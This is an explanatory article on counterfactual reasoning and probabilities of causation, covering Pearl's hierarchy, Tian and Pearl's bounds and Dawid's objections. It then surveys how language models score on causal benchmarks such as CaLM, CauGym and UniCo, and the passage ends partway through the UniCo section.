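# How well language models compute probabilities of causation and answer counterfactual benchmark questions

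## Counterfactual questions and why data may not settle them

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, would a patient who took a drug and recovered have recovered without it? Doctors, engineers tracing a fault, and courts deciding who pays for an injury all want answers to such questions. According to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, civil courts treat a defendant's action as the cause of an injury if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred without it. A probability of causation is the probability that an outcome would have been different if its supposed cause had been absent instead of present, or the reverse. *Probabilities of causation* (1999) formally defined these probabilities and showed when statistical data are enough to learn them.

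Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise, such as how a patient who took a drug would have done without it. Nobody can observe this, because the patient did take the drug. Researchers still test language models on such questions and mark the answers right or wrong, so it matters what a right answer could be based on.

### One patient, three questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a "ladder of causation". In a drug example, X is 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not.

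The first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation is about seeing, such as what share of the patients who took a drug recovered. This share is written P(Y = 1 | X = 1), and anyone with the hospital's records can calculate it. The second rung is about doing, such as what share of patients would recover if everyone were given the drug, whatever their doctors had planned. Pearl writes this share P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and a randomised trial measures it. The third rung is about counterfactuals, which start from a case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a patient took the drug and recovered, how likely is it that the same patient would not have recovered without it?

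The three answers can differ widely. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant people and harms everyone else. In the records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But survival would be 25% if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did. For a patient who took the drug and survived, the chance that they would have died without it is 30%, because every treated survivor is resistant and a resistant person survives untreated with probability 0.7.

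The difference between doing and imagining is the less familiar one. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) illustrate it in *Causal Inference* with a bet that pays $10,000 for correctly guessing a coin flip. A player guesses heads and loses. On average, guessing heads wins as much as guessing tails, so the average effect of the choice is zero. But because this player guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won the $10,000.

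### Structural causal models, the do-operator and potential outcomes

Calculating any of this requires a description of how the outcome comes about, which a structural causal model supplies. The model consists of background factors, which it does not explain; variables that it does explain; one equation for each explained variable, giving its value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors; and a probability distribution over the background factors. That distribution is the only source of randomness in the model. Once the background factors have values, the equations determine everything else, so one setting of the background factors can represent one patient, with a particular constitution and history.

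The do-operator changes a model's equations. The operation do(X = 1) replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation and the background distribution unchanged. In the drug example, this makes prescription independent of blood pressure, which is why the survival figures for intervening differ so much from those for observing.

The value that Y takes for a given individual after such a change is a potential outcome. If the treatment is a drug that patients either take or don't, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. Statisticians developed this notation separately from Pearl's equations, beginning with Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomised experiments, and either notation works for the questions here. To connect potential outcomes with data, statisticians assume consistency, which means that the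 recorded outcome for a patient who took the drug is Y(1). That patient's Y(0) can never be observed, which Wang and colleagues call by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

A trial that assigns the drug at random can estimate the population average of Y(1) from the treated group and of Y(0) from the untreated group. But it can't show how the two outcomes are paired within each person, and the question about the recovered patient depends on that pairing.

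### Abduction, action and prediction

Calculating a counterfactual from a complete structural causal model takes three steps. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) has an example with two variables. Bob goes to 90% of the parties Ann goes to and 10% of the parties she misses. Tonight both stayed home. Would Bob have gone if Ann had?

Suppose first that Bob's anger explains all the exceptions. On one occasion in ten, he is angry with Ann and does the opposite of what she does. Otherwise he does the same as her. The explained variables are Ann's attendance and Bob's attendance, and Bob's anger is a background factor with probability 0.1.

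1. *Abduction* uses what happened to update beliefs about the background factors. An angry Bob would have gone to a party that Ann missed. He stayed at home, so he was not angry, and the probability of anger falls from 0.1 to 0.
2. *Action* changes the supposed cause with the do-operator. Ann is now at the party, whatever kept her at home in fact.
3. *Prediction* runs the equations forward with the updated background factors. Bob is not angry, so he does what Ann does, and he goes.

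The answer is 100%. Someone who skipped the first step and only looked up how often Bob joins Ann would have said 90%, which is a correct answer to a second-rung question. The calculation is counterfactual because the background factors keep the same values in the actual and the imagined evening, so evidence about one applies to the other. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test question that states the value of every background factor requires no abduction, so it is an ordinary forward calculation in counterfactual wording.

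The same attendance record gives a different answer if the exceptions have a different cause. If Bob misses some of Ann's parties because he is ill or has a paper to finish, Balke and Pearl put the answer at 90%. His absence tonight, when Ann also stayed away, is then no evidence about whether he was free to come.

### Why a perfect experiment can leave the question open

Often no experiment can remove this dependence on the mechanism, and an example with two coin flips shows why.

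Imagine a trial with unlimited participants and no dropouts. A fair coin decides whether each patient gets the drug (X = 1) or not (X = 0). A second fair coin, U, is unobserved and represents everything else about the patient that matters. In model A, recovery is Y = U, so the patient recovers whenever U = 1 and the drug has no effect. In model B, Y = X xor U, so the patient recovers when exactly one of X and U equals 1. The drug then cures the patients with U = 0 and prevents recovery in those with U = 1.

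| X (drug) | U (hidden coin) | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. A trial of the drug that doesn't measure U therefore couldn't distinguish between the models, however large it was.

For the patient with X = 1 and Y = 1, abduction in model A gives U = 1. Setting X to 0 does not change Y, so the patient still recovers. In model B, the same observations imply U = 0. Setting X to 0 then gives Y = 0, so the patient does not recover. The probability that this recovery depended on the drug is therefore 0 in model A and 1 in model B. Bareinboim and colleagues get the same two probabilities from a pair of models that differs from this one only in labelling, with a patient who took the treatment and died.

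Bareinboim and colleagues also proved a general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. If one draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability is zero that all its second-rung facts determine all its third-rung facts. So even a researcher with the results of every possible experiment on the variables would almost always be unable to answer some counterfactual questions.

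Under the theorem, data can still settle some counterfactual questions, such as the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the average difference the treatment made to those who received it. In an ideal randomised trial, chance alone determines who is treated, so the effect on the treated patients equals the average effect in the whole trial. It is harder to settle whether a particular patient's recovery depended on the drug, because that requires knowing both of the patient's potential outcomes, with the drug and without it.

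### Identified, unidentified and bounded answers

A quantity is identified if every structural causal model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives it the same value. Models A and B both meet these conditions but give different answers for the recovered patient, so that answer is unidentified. Identification depends on the data and assumptions given. The trial results alone allow any value from 0 to 1, but adding model B's equation fixes the answer at 1.

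Usually the range is narrower than that. The lowest and highest values that the data and assumptions allow are the bounds. Bob's case shows how one finds them. Whatever his reasons, each evening belongs to one of four types: Bob stays at home whatever Ann does, goes only if Ann goes, goes only if Ann does not, or goes whatever Ann does. Call the probabilities of the last three types f (follows), s (spites) and w (goes whatever she does), and assume that nothing influences both Ann's plans and Bob's type. The attendance record then gives two equations:

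f + w = 0.9 (Bob's attendance when Ann goes)

s + w = 0.1 (his attendance when she does not)

When both are absent, it is either an evening when Bob stays at home regardless or one when he follows Ann. These two types have a combined probability of 0.9, so the probability that he would have come if Ann had is f / 0.9. Since w can be anything from 0 to 0.1, f lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and the answer lies between about 89% and 100%, with the angry Bob at 100%.

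An added assumption can narrow the range to a single value. Suppose Bob is never spiteful, so s = 0. Then w = 0.1, f = 0.8, and the answer is 8/9, or about 89%. The assumption that a cause never prevents the outcome in any individual case is called monotonicity. We cannot confirm it from the attendance record, because a Bob who is sometimes spiteful could produce the same record.

Evidence of a different kind can also help. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2021) imagine a randomised trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug might affect nobody, or it might save 10% of people and kill another 10%. The trial is consistent with any share of people saved from 0 to 10%, and a patient considering the drug for temporary pain relief would care a great deal which is true. Mueller and Pearl then add a survey of patients who chose for themselves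 whether to take it. If everyone in the survey survived, the drug must affect somebody, because otherwise 10% would have died whatever they chose. If instead all the takers died and all the avoiders survived, the drug saves no one, because anyone it saves would survive with it and die without it.

Unlike the margin of error on an opinion poll, bounds do not shrink as the sample grows. The gap between models A and B would be just as wide with a million more patients. In *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, Maringgele (2025) follows the economist Charles Manski in describing a trade-off between informativeness and credibility. Stronger assumptions give a narrower answer but raise the risk that it is wrong. A range can still be useful. In Maringgele's hypothetical case, an educational programme has an average effect of about zero, yet the bounds show that between 12% and 23% of students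 benefited, which is a reason to look for those students before scrapping the programme.

### How a benchmark obtains an answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Its designers can write a key for events that nobody observed because they also invent the world that the questions describe. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from a deterministic structural causal model, describes it in sentences with invented names for the variables (one thing causes a second, which causes a third), and asks whether the last event would occur without the first. The equations determine whether the answer is yes or no. CLadder, a question generator released in 2023, uses a similar method with probabilities. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) explains that the program samples a type of problem, a causal graph and a set of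 probabilities, turns them into an English yes-or-no question, and computes the answer from them. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) draw random graphs of ten variables and give each variable an equation with random weights and its own background factor. They estimate the probabilities that a question needs by sampling from the finished causal model, and then fill in templates for the question and its worked solution.

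Such a key is reliable only if the question contains enough information to determine it. If a question gives only the trial results, its key could be "1" if the author used model B or "0" if the author used model A, and a reader could not work out which. Vashishtha and colleagues address this explicitly in their programming problems. Each problem is a short program with a hidden number, and they compute the key by rerunning the program with a changed input and the same hidden number. In some problems, several hidden numbers fit what the language model was shown, so the key is the full set of outcomes those numbers produce, and a partly complete set earns partial credit.

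Answer keys are also used for training, and much of the experimental work compares language models trained in different ways. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working before it answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specialised collection of examples. In this literature the word usually means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Chen and colleagues obtained theirs by giving a larger model the correct steps and having it rewrite them in natural prose. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. Online methods score new attempts by the model being trained, in this case on the final answer and its format, and need no worked solutions. Offline methods use a fixed collection of good and bad attempts gathered beforehand. All these methods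 rely on the key to choose which solutions to imitate or which attempts to reward, so any assumption hidden in the key is also trained into the model.

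## The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, and their bounds

Pearl defined three probabilities of causation in the 1999 paper *Probabilities of causation*. In a 2000 paper whose title begins with the same words, Jin Tian and Pearl worked out how tightly data can bound these probabilities. X and Y now stand for any cause and outcome, and Y(1) and Y(0) are again a person's outcomes with and without the cause.

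- The probability of necessity (PN) is P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Given that cause and outcome both occurred, it is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Given that neither occurred, it is the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0). It is the share of the whole population for whom the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

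A court needs PN when a patient blames a drug for an injury. PS matters to a policy maker who wants to know how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy, unexposed people.

Suppose a coin flip decides which patients in a large trial get a drug, and 80% of the treated patients recover, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.8, against 30% of the untreated, P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.3. The average treatment effect is the difference, 0.5. It equals the share of patients who would recover only with the drug minus the share who would recover only without it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the first of these shares. An average effect of 0.5 could mean that the drug helps 50% of patients and harms nobody, or that it helps 70% and harms 20%.

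PN is also easy to confuse with the conditional probability of not recovering given no treatment, which is 70% here. PN is the probability that a patient who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. Such patients may be hardier than average and more likely to have recovered anyway, whereas the 70% describes all untreated patients, including any who are too ill for the drug to save.

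### Bounds from a trial combined with records

Tian and Pearl's most general bounds use two kinds of data. A randomised trial gives P(Y(1) = 1) and P(Y(0) = 1), the recovery rates if everyone took the drug and if no one did. Records of patients who chose whether to take the drug give joint probabilities such as P(X = 1, Y = 1), the share who took the drug and recovered. Recovery rates in the trial and the records can differ, as the survival rates did in the blood-pressure example.

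Tian and Pearl divide the population into eight groups, according to whether a person would recover with the drug, whether the same person would recover without it, and whether that person in fact took it. Nobody knows the sizes of the groups, but the data fix some of their sums. Those who took the drug and recovered, for instance, consist of one group who would have recovered anyway and another who would not. PN is the size of the second of these groups divided by the size of both together. Finding its lowest and highest possible values is a linear programme, which means maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. A computer program by Alexander Balke solves it in symbols and returns these formulas:

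max{0, [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(Y(0) = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 0)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)}

max{0, [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(X = 1, Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)}

The upper bound on PN can be found by counting people. The trial gives P(Y(0) = 0), the share of people who would not recover without the drug. Some of them did not take it, and the records give their share, P(X = 0, Y = 0). Subtracting this leaves the share who took the drug and would not have recovered without it. This group includes every patient whose recovery depended on the drug, so dividing its share by P(X = 1, Y = 1), the share who took the drug and recovered, gives the upper bound.

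The remainder may also include people who took the drug and did not recover. Their share is at most P(X = 1, Y = 0). Subtracting this maximum from the remainder leaves P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1), the numerator of the lower bound. The formulas include 0 and 1 because a probability cannot fall outside that range.

The terms for PS come from the same count in reverse. Subtracting those who took the drug and recovered from everyone who would recover if all took it gives the term for the upper bound. Also subtracting those who recovered without the drug gives the term for the lower bound.

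These bounds are sharp, meaning that for each end of the range, some structural causal model fits all the data and has exactly that value. No method can narrow the range without further information or assumptions. Both kinds of data are also necessary. Tian and Pearl show that when patients choose their own treatment, PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1 given only the trial results or only the records.

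### The simpler form for a randomised cause

If a coin flip decides who takes the drug, the recovery rate of the untreated is also the rate everyone would have without it, so P(Y(0) = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = 0). Putting this into the general bounds makes the share of patients who were treated cancel out:

max{0, 1 − P(Y = 1 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, P(Y = 0 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1)}

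max{0, [P(Y = 1 | X = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)] / P(Y = 0 | X = 0)} ≤ PS ≤ min{1, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) / P(Y = 0 | X = 0)}

For the trial in which 80% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients recover, PN is at least 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625 and at most 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. PS is at least 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714 and at most 1.

The lower bound on PN depends only on the relative risk, which is the outcome rate with the cause divided by the rate without it. If the relative risk exceeds 2, PN exceeds one half, and Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding a defendant responsible. This rule is cautious, because a plaintiff can fail the test even when the drug more likely than not caused the injury. For example, if an injury strikes 50% of people who take a drug and 40% of those who do not, the relative risk is only 1.25, but PN could be anything from 0.2 to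 1.

### Several answers from the same trial

Patients fall into four types, as Bob's evenings did. The table shows three ways to divide the population among these types, all of which fit the 80% and 30% figures exactly.

| | No one harmed (monotonicity) | Independent responses | Most harm the trial allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with the drug | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
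| Recovers either way | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Does not recover either way | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| PN | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| PS | 0.714 | 0.80 | 1 |

The top row is PNS. In a randomised trial like this one, PN is PNS divided by 0.8, the share who would recover with the drug, and PS is PNS divided by 0.7, the share who would not recover without it.

Monotonicity rules out patients who recover only without the drug, and PN and PS then equal their lower bounds. The count above shows why for PN. The lower bound assumes that everyone who took the drug and did not recover would also have failed to recover without it. When the drug never prevents a recovery, this is true. With both trial data and records, the point formulas are therefore

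PN = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0)

and for a randomised cause the formula for PN reduces to 1 − P(Y = 1 | X = 0) / P(Y = 1 | X = 1). Epidemiologists know this last expression as the excess risk ratio and often label it the "attributable fraction". Tian and Pearl object to the label, because the ratio measures attribution only if nothing confounds cause and outcome and the cause never prevents the outcome. Authors who report it rarely state either condition.

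The independent-response assumption is that knowing how a patient does with the drug gives no information about how the same patient would do without it. PN is then the share of untreated patients who do not recover, 0.7, and PS is the share of treated patients who do, 0.8. Under this assumption, the conditional probabilities that looked like a mistake earlier are correct. Bob's illnesses and unfinished papers in the party example had the same effect as this assumption. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a family of models that lead to the assumption, in which random noise operates separately in the actual and the imagined world.

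Neither assumption is obviously right for a real drug. Monotonicity is hard to defend for a treatment with dangerous side effects. Independence is doubtful if some patients are hardier and do better with or without the drug. More than 24% would then recover either way, and PN would be below 0.7. The trial results are consistent with every column of the table, so a benchmark question that gives only the two percentages has a single correct PN only under an added assumption.

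Records can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. If the drug never prevents recovery, the recovery rate among people choosing for themselves must lie between the rate when nobody takes it and the rate when everybody does. Mueller and Pearl's survey in which everyone survived fails the equivalent test for deaths, because 10% died in the trial both with and without the drug, so the survey's death rate would also have to be 10%. Passing the test is weak evidence for monotonicity, since the combined recovery rate within the 80/30 trial lies between 30% and 80% whatever the drug does to individuals.

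### A lawsuit that the combined data settle

Tian and Pearl also give an invented lawsuit in which the two kinds of data together narrow the bounds to a single value. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom and died, and the manufacturer is being sued. Here Y = 1 means death. In the manufacturer's randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. The manufacturer argues that this increase is too small to make the drug the likely cause of his death. The plaintiff replies that Mr. A, unlike the trial's patients, chose to take the drug, and produces records of people who also chose for themselves.

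| Deaths per 1,000 | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| Records of patients' own choices | 2 | 28 |

If Mr. A were a typical trial patient, the trial would give a lower bound on PN of 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. Combining the trial with the records raises the lower bound to 1, which proves the plaintiff's case. This is true even though the records alone look better for the manufacturer than the trial does, since users of the drug died far less often than non-users. The records have equal numbers of users and non-users, so the overall death rate is 0.015, and the share who both used the drug and died is 0.001. The lower bound is therefore (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1.

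Counting deaths in a group of 2,000 people, half of whom chose the drug, makes this less surprising. According to the trial, 28 of them would die if nobody took the drug. The records show 28 deaths among those who did not take it, so everyone who took it would have lived without it, including the two who died. Tian and Pearl suggest that terminally ill patients were avoiding the drug, which would explain why so few of its users died.

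The conclusion follows with certainty from the death rates, without assuming monotonicity. But Tian and Pearl chose the figures to make the point, and the bound is very sensitive to them. If 15 rather than 14 patients per 1,000 had died in the trial's untreated group, the numerator would be zero and PN could be anything from 0 to 1. With 13, the two studies would be inconsistent, because the records would show more deaths without the drug than the trial's death rate allows. A real court would have to allow for sampling error of that size and be satisfied that the trial and the records drew on the same population.

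The example has a second patient, Mr. B, who has not taken the drug, has survived so far, and is thinking of starting. His estimated risk of death is 0.2% from the records and 1.6% from the trial, but neither estimate is specific to people who avoided the drug and lived. Mr. B needs PS, which is. Although the same figures settle Mr. A's case, the combined bounds only place PS between 0.2% and 3.1%, a fifteenfold range. Assuming that the drug never prevents a death reduces PS to 0.2%.

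### Narrower and more general bounds

Information about the patients can tighten the bounds, and it can also show that a harmless-looking assumption is false. Dawid and Musio show how to use a covariate, a characteristic that patients have before treatment. Suppose 60% of the patients in the 80/30 trial carry a gene. All the carriers recover with the drug and none without it. Of the other patients, 50% recover with it and 75% without it. The overall rates are still 80% and 30%.

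Among patients who took the drug and recovered but have not had a gene test, three quarters are carriers, who certainly needed the drug. For the rest, PN lies between 0 and 0.5, so the overall PN is between 0.75 and 0.875. This range excludes both 0.625, the value under monotonicity, and 0.7, the value under independence, although both assumptions fit the trial data perfectly when the gene was ignored.

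Applying the independence assumption separately to carriers and non-carriers gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.81. The assumption therefore gives a definite answer only once we also specify which of the patient's characteristics stay the same in the imagined world. Dawid and Musio call that choice "a matter of imagination rather than science" and think it should depend on the problem. They give the example of American states that sued tobacco companies over health costs, claiming that the companies had concealed the dangers of smoking. Had smokers known and quit, they might have lived longer and cost the health services more. The states' claim makes sense only if we imagine people with the same lifespans but better health.

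Other researchers have extended the method to cases where the causal structure is only partly known. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) adds whatever is known about covariates, and about variables that lie between cause and outcome, as further constraints on the optimisation. It can use data on two covariates even if no study measured both together. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) requires no diagram. A counterfactual question implies that some variables come before others, and the paper proves that this ordering is enough to compute sharp bounds by linear programming for any such question about discrete variables.

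Tian and Pearl's formulas cover only causes and outcomes with two values. Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, gave explicit formulas for any number of values. In an invented example with three blood-pressure treatments, they show that between 50.9% and 58.8% of patients would do well on the first, badly on the second and moderately on the third. An earlier method gave a lower bound of 42.8%, which was too low to show that these patients were a majority. They checked that their bounds were sharp, but only for variables with three or four values. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that the bounds are sharp for any number of values.

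### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has long doubted whether quantities like PN belong in statistics. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objects that no one can observe counterfactual outcomes or test assumptions about them by experiment, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In the 80/30 trial, for example, the choice between a PN of 0.625 and 0.7 depends on such an assumption.

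Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that the objection is either empty or self-contradictory. He argued that an error in the assumptions does no harm if the conclusions have no practical consequences, and that any consequences they do have provide a test. In his example, someone's headache went away after they took an aspirin. Pearl treats the claim that the aspirin cured it as a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time, which researchers could check by following people through many headaches.

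PN can be measured in some cases. If the illness in the 80/30 trial kept coming back, doctors could withhold the drug from patients who had recovered on it and see how many failed to recover. If each patient's type were permanent, the share who failed would equal PN. Pearl acknowledges that this assumes people do not change between episodes, and says the assumption is also testable in principle. Dawid and Musio think a patient's responses usually vary by chance from one episode to the next. If each episode were a fresh draw, 70% would fail to recover without the drug next time, whatever PN had been the first time. The test also cannot help the court set damages in Mr. A's case, which depend on PN, because nothing that happens after the verdict will show whether he would have lived.

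A better reply to Dawid is that one can report only the bounds. The range from 0.625 to 0.875 requires no assumption about how the two potential outcomes are related, because it covers every possibility. It still depends on the assumptions that the potential outcomes are well defined, that the trial was properly randomised, and that the patient in question resembles those in the trial.

Dawid's later work accepts bounds of this kind. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that even the best possible data on a treatment's effects leave some uncertainty about individual causation, and that an interval can express it. Dawid and Musio distinguish between asking what a treatment will do and asking what caused something that has already happened. They discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. A woman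 deciding whether to take Lipitor can compare two forecasts without using counterfactuals. If she has taken it and developed diabetes, the only open question is whether the drug caused the diabetes, and Dawid and Musio accept that this question needs counterfactuals. They recommend the same interval for it as Tian and Pearl, which for the 80/30 trial again runs from 0.625 to 0.875.

Researchers disagree about whether such quantities should guide treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call Pearl's proposals for doing so "dangerously misguided" and prefer ordinary decision theory, which compares the outcomes expected from each option. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the practice and proves that a consistent theory of choice can include preferences that depend on what would have happened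 otherwise. It argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which preferences to hold. For example, a doctor may think it worse to lose a patient who would have lived without treatment than one who would have died anyway. A doctor with that preference could still conclude from the 80/30 trial only that the drug harms between 0% and 20% of the trial's patients.

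## Calculating necessity and sufficiency from stated probabilities

Tian and Pearl's formulas give bounds on PN and PS from a few probabilities, so one way to test a language model is to supply the probabilities and check its answer. Researchers have built three large sets of such questions: CaLM in 2024, and CauGym and UniCo in 2026. Accuracy on them ranges from zero to 94%, depending on the model, its training, and the type of answer required.

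### Questions that ask for a bound

*Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced CaLM, a benchmark of 126,334 questions in English and Chinese, and tested 28 models on it. A PN or PS question in CaLM describes a causal graph in sentences, gives a few probabilities, and asks for either the lower or the upper bound.

In one PS question, education affects job performance, performance affects salary, and performance and salary both affect job satisfaction. The probability of a low salary is 0.0539 for people with excellent performance and 0.0857 overall. The probability that someone has both poor performance and a low salary is 0.0585. The task is to find the lower bound on the probability that a person with poor performance and a low salary would have had a high salary if their performance had been excellent.

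Let X = 1 mean excellent performance and Y = 1 a high salary. Education influences salary only through performance, so the graph has no common cause of X and Y. The share of excellent performers with a high salary, 1 − 0.0539 = 0.9461, is then also the share of people who would have one if everybody performed excellently. That gives P(Y(1) = 1). The overall share with a high salary, P(Y = 1), is 1 − 0.0857 = 0.9143. Tian and Pearl's lower bound on PS is then

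[P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y = 1)] / P(X = 0, Y = 0) = (0.9461 − 0.9143) / 0.0585 = 0.5436

which matches the answer key. The same figures imply an upper bound of 1, but this question does not ask for it.

Chen and colleagues tried nine kinds of prompt on each model. Averaged over these prompts, GPT-4 had the highest accuracy, with 14.5% on PN and 12.6% on PS. The median accuracy across all model-prompt pairs was 0.3% for PN and zero for PS. GPT-4's PN accuracy was about 7% with the plain question and 50.2% with a prompt that included hand-written reasoning, which also raised its PS accuracy to 46.8%.

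With the hand-written reasoning, GPT-4 correctly answered 42% of the probability of necessity (PN) questions about small graphs and 58% of those about larger ones. Larger graphs do not complicate the formula, which uses the same few numbers however many other variables the question includes.

### CauGym before and after training

CauGym is the question set used in the post-training study by Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with CaLM's. It reuses CaLM's method of generating questions and covers seven quantities: PN, PS, the average treatment effect, the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT), and three measures that separate a cause's direct influence from its influence through an intermediate variable. The main comparison uses a smaller version of CaLM. The questions ask for four decimal places, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly. Each score is the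 average of five runs.

The table gives the share of correct answers. It includes the average treatment effect for comparison, because calculating that effect also takes only a few steps of arithmetic.

| Model | PN | PS | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.760 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.840 |
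| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| 14B model, before training | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.594 |
| 14B model, after cold start | 0.788 | 0.714 | 0.634 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 0.858 | 0.766 | 0.852 |
| + DPO (offline) | 0.806 | 0.708 | 0.656 |
| + KTO (offline) | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| + PPO (online) | 0.940 | 0.902 | 0.972 |
| + GRPO (online) | 0.928 | 0.866 | 0.990 |

The 14B model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Its "cold start" was supervised fine-tuning on a small amount of data, which was enough for it to match the larger model on PN and come within nine points of it on PS.

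Chen and colleagues then trained the cold-start model further with five methods, using 3,500 questions for each. The two online reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, did best. Both reward attempts that score better than expected. GRPO uses the average score of the model's own attempts at the same question as the expected score, while PPO trains a second network to predict it. GRPO had the highest average over the seven tasks, 0.935, although PPO was slightly ahead on PN and PS.

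A model could do well here by memorising the wording of the questions, so Chen and colleagues also tested altered versions. In one set, another language model had rephrased every question. A second set was also reworded, and it left out the line that names the quantity, such as "Consider the probability of necessity". Every question in a third set has a confounder, a variable Z that influences both cause and outcome. The solver then has to calculate the outcome rate under intervention as a weighted average:

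P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z

For a PN question, this average gives the rate of the outcome without the cause, which the general bounds require. The results below are percentages over all seven tasks.

| Model | Original | Rephrased | Quantity not named | Confounder in every question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 57 | 65 | 38 | 41 |
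| 14B, cold start | 51 | 47 | 34 | 39 |
| 14B, supervised fine-tuning | 70 | 62 | 40 | 54 |
| 14B, average of PPO and GRPO | 93 | 86 | 90 | 84 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model depend on the line naming the quantity, while online reinforcement learning (GRPO) largely did not. In an error analysis of PN and PS individually, the GRPO model still answered 92% of PN questions and 91% of PS questions correctly without that line, compared with 65% and 53% for the model with supervised fine-tuning. Removing the line is a fairly easy test for these two quantities, though, because the question still asks for a bound on the probability that an outcome would have been different, and none of the other five tasks asks for a bound.

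### UniCo's single values

In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask models for the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) as single numbers. Their question set, UniCo, has 66,603 training questions and 13,321 test questions. Its 18 question types range from calculating simple probabilities to deciding whether data can identify an effect.

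Their program makes each question by sampling a graph of three to ten variables, each with two possible values and at most two direct causes. It then samples a probability for each variable under every combination of its causes' values. The question may present this model in symbols, as a Python function that simulates it, or as a story. In one story, the variables are a dispute between the Argentine government and the Church, a bishop's response, the government's decision whether to dismiss him, and public opinion about religious freedom.

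These probabilities alone do not determine PN or PS, so Dai and colleagues add an assumption about the background factors. They give each variable a separate hidden coin, called a selector, for every combination of its causes' values, and assume that all the coins are independent. In the salary example, each person has one coin that decides their salary if they perform poorly and another that decides it if they perform excellently. The first coin gives a high salary with probability 0.8819, calculated from the question's numbers, and the second with probability 0.9461.

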